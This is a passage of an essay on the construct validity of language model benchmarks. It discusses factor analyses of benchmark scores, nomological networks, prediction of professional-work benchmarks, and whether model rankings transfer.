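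Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to control for one known cause of the general factor, the number of parameters in a model. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logical deduction to recognising sarcasm. After the effect of size was subtracted from the scores on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but much of it remained.

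Kearns then combined two existing approaches. Ordinary factor models treat each score as a mixture of hidden abilities and error, but ignore size. Scaling laws predict scores from size. A later version of them predicts scores from a summary of the model's other results instead, but leaves no room for errors peculiar to one test, such as a confusing instruction. In simplified form, the combined model is

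ability = *w* × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

transformed score = *L* × ability + error

The weight *w* measures how strongly an ability grows with size, and *L* how much a task depends on that ability. The second line adds up five such terms, one for each ability. The transformation accounts for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near the top.

An ordinary factor model of the raw scores produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the combined model, which transformed the scores and included size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But the transformation, not the information about size, seems to have broken up that factor, because a version that transformed the scores and left size out gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

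Including size improved the model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. On measures of fit alone, it did slightly worse than the version without size, but still well by the usual standards.

Kearns also fitted each approach to the lower-scoring 80% of models on a task that hadn't been used to estimate abilities, then tested how well it predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for the newer scaling-law method and 1.16 for the combined model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task that involves working out when someone could have been somewhere. Without that task, the two errors would be 0.99 and 0.89.

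The factors don't correspond neatly to reasoning either. The second includes logical deduction and spotting fallacies, but depends more on sarcasm and humour. The third covers tracking objects and events over several steps. All 19 tasks are multiple choice, so the study can't show whether any of these factors extend to open-ended tasks.

### What validation requires

Correlations can support several interpretations. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts from psychology and education of what else a tester needs.

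The first comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of lawful relations that connects it to other constructs and to observable things. They imagine a test of proneness to anxiety whose scores correlate with sweating under threat of failure, with how tense acquaintances think the person is, and with another anxiety test. The scores don't correlate with social class or career plans, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead. A theory of anxiety has to predict this whole pattern, and no single correlation can establish what the test measures.

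Messick and, later, the testing theorist Michael Kane ask whether evidence supports each step of the argument from a score to its use. Suppose a council wants to let a model plan studies because the model did well on the correlation items. The council would need evidence that the model would do well on more such items, that those items require causal reasoning, and that this kind of causal reasoning is enough to plan a study. It would also need to consider the consequences of a bad plan.

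The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposes a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. By this standard, the correlation items wouldn't validly measure causal reasoning if models differed only in how well they had learned the stock reply, even if the scores accurately predicted performance on other work.

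Freiesleben argues that the network is the best starting point for language models. Borsboom's account requires something inside the model that corresponds to the word "reasoning", but researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrower behaviour, such as addition. The argument from score to use avoids this problem but does little to settle what reasoning is. Kane also accepts that arguments about theoretical abilities usually depend on a network.

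A tester who follows this advice would write the network before any test items. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an established account of human abilities that divides reasoning into narrower tasks and relates it to abilities such as working memory. The tester then builds benchmarks for the tasks, combines them into a reasoning score, and checks whether the score correlates with working memory but not with, for example, emotional intelligence. Such checks are easier with models than with people, because one model can take any number of tests.

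Borsboom objects to this approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so a good match with the network is at least necessary. Even without a known cause, a match would partly justify using words such as "reasoning" for models.

The general factor makes the objection harder to answer. If larger models do better at everything, reasoning scores will correlate with working memory scores whether or not the abilities are related as the theory describes. Reasoning scores would also correlate with emotional intelligence scores, which the theory doesn't predict. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first when results and theory conflict, but a tester who always did so could never discover that the theory was wrong for models.

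There is already some evidence against applying the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities to language models. In a 2024 study that Kearns describes, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark results from 591 models into the theory's abilities and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Kearns argues for building theories from the models' own results because models, unlike people, can be trained on test questions and improve predictably with size.

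The network is most useful when it makes predictions that a general factor wouldn't. Cronbach and Meehl include experiments as well as correlations, and one of their examples is coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test can still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. A tester could train a model on correlation items from a generator and then give it the tutoring study. If the model answered the items better but its plans didn't improve, that would suggest it had learned the format. This experiment is also closer to what Borsboom asks for, because the tester changes a model instead of only comparing models that already differ.

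### Predicting professional work

Someone choosing a model may only need to know whether its score on a templated test predicts how well it will do their work. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a purely predictive claim involves no interpretation of what the test measures.

Zhu partly answered this question using a public leaderboard from July 2026. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate professional work or long tasks with tools. One, GDPval, consists of tasks from paid occupations. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The data covered 96 configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings.

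| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained in the four work benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

A plain average was therefore a good predictor, and separating the results into three factors improved the predictions only slightly. The improvement depended on the statistical method. With methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average. The work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, so they seem to measure much the same thing as the other benchmarks.

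Each prediction used 11 benchmarks, including the other three work benchmarks, which probably made it more accurate. Zhu didn't try predicting all four work benchmarks from academic tests alone. Still, the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, so academic scores would probably have predicted them fairly well too. The study compares benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so it doesn't test whether any of them predict how satisfied a client would be with a model's work.

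### Two models with the same score

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks rankings are the most dependable thing benchmarks provide. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them badly broken but fixable. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) covers criticisms including competitive pressure to game the tests, models that exploit quirks in the data, and poor transfer to the real world. Benchmarks have still driven decades of progress despite these problems, which needs explaining.

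*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* distinguishes between scores and rankings. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models tends to stay the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

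Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are a hard case for this view because they nearly tie on Epoch's index, yet Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 17 points on Epoch's own tasks. Strictly, the ranking didn't fail to transfer, since a tie doesn't predict an order. But buyers often have to choose between a few leading models with similar scores, and a ranking that can't separate those models is of little use to them.

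Zhu's results suggest that such gaps should be common. When Zhu predicted a work benchmark from the average of the others, the typical error was 0.474 standard deviations. If those errors are independent, two models with the same average would typically differ on the work benchmark by

0.474 × √2 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations

An index can predict most of the differences across a wide range of models and still miss a large difference between two of them.

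Comparing only the leading models also weakens the correlation itself. If *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the spread of index scores in the smaller group as a share of the full spread, the correlation within the group is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

as long as the index predicts work equally well at every level. With an *r* of 0.8 and a group whose scores are spread a quarter as widely, the correlation drops to about 0.32. A templated test could therefore be good at separating weak models from strong ones and nearly useless for choosing among the strongest.

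The ImageNot comparison was also more controlled than any between finished language models. Every design trained on the same new images, whereas each AI company chooses its own training data and may include far more benchmark-style questions than its rivals. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt proposes correcting for this by giving all models the same practice on the type of task before comparing them.

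If Fable moved ahead of Astra on the index after equal practice, their earlier tie was probably due to Astra's better preparation, a form of construct-irrelevant easiness. If they stayed level, the index more likely leaves out something that Epoch's tasks require, such as finding faults in a first draft.
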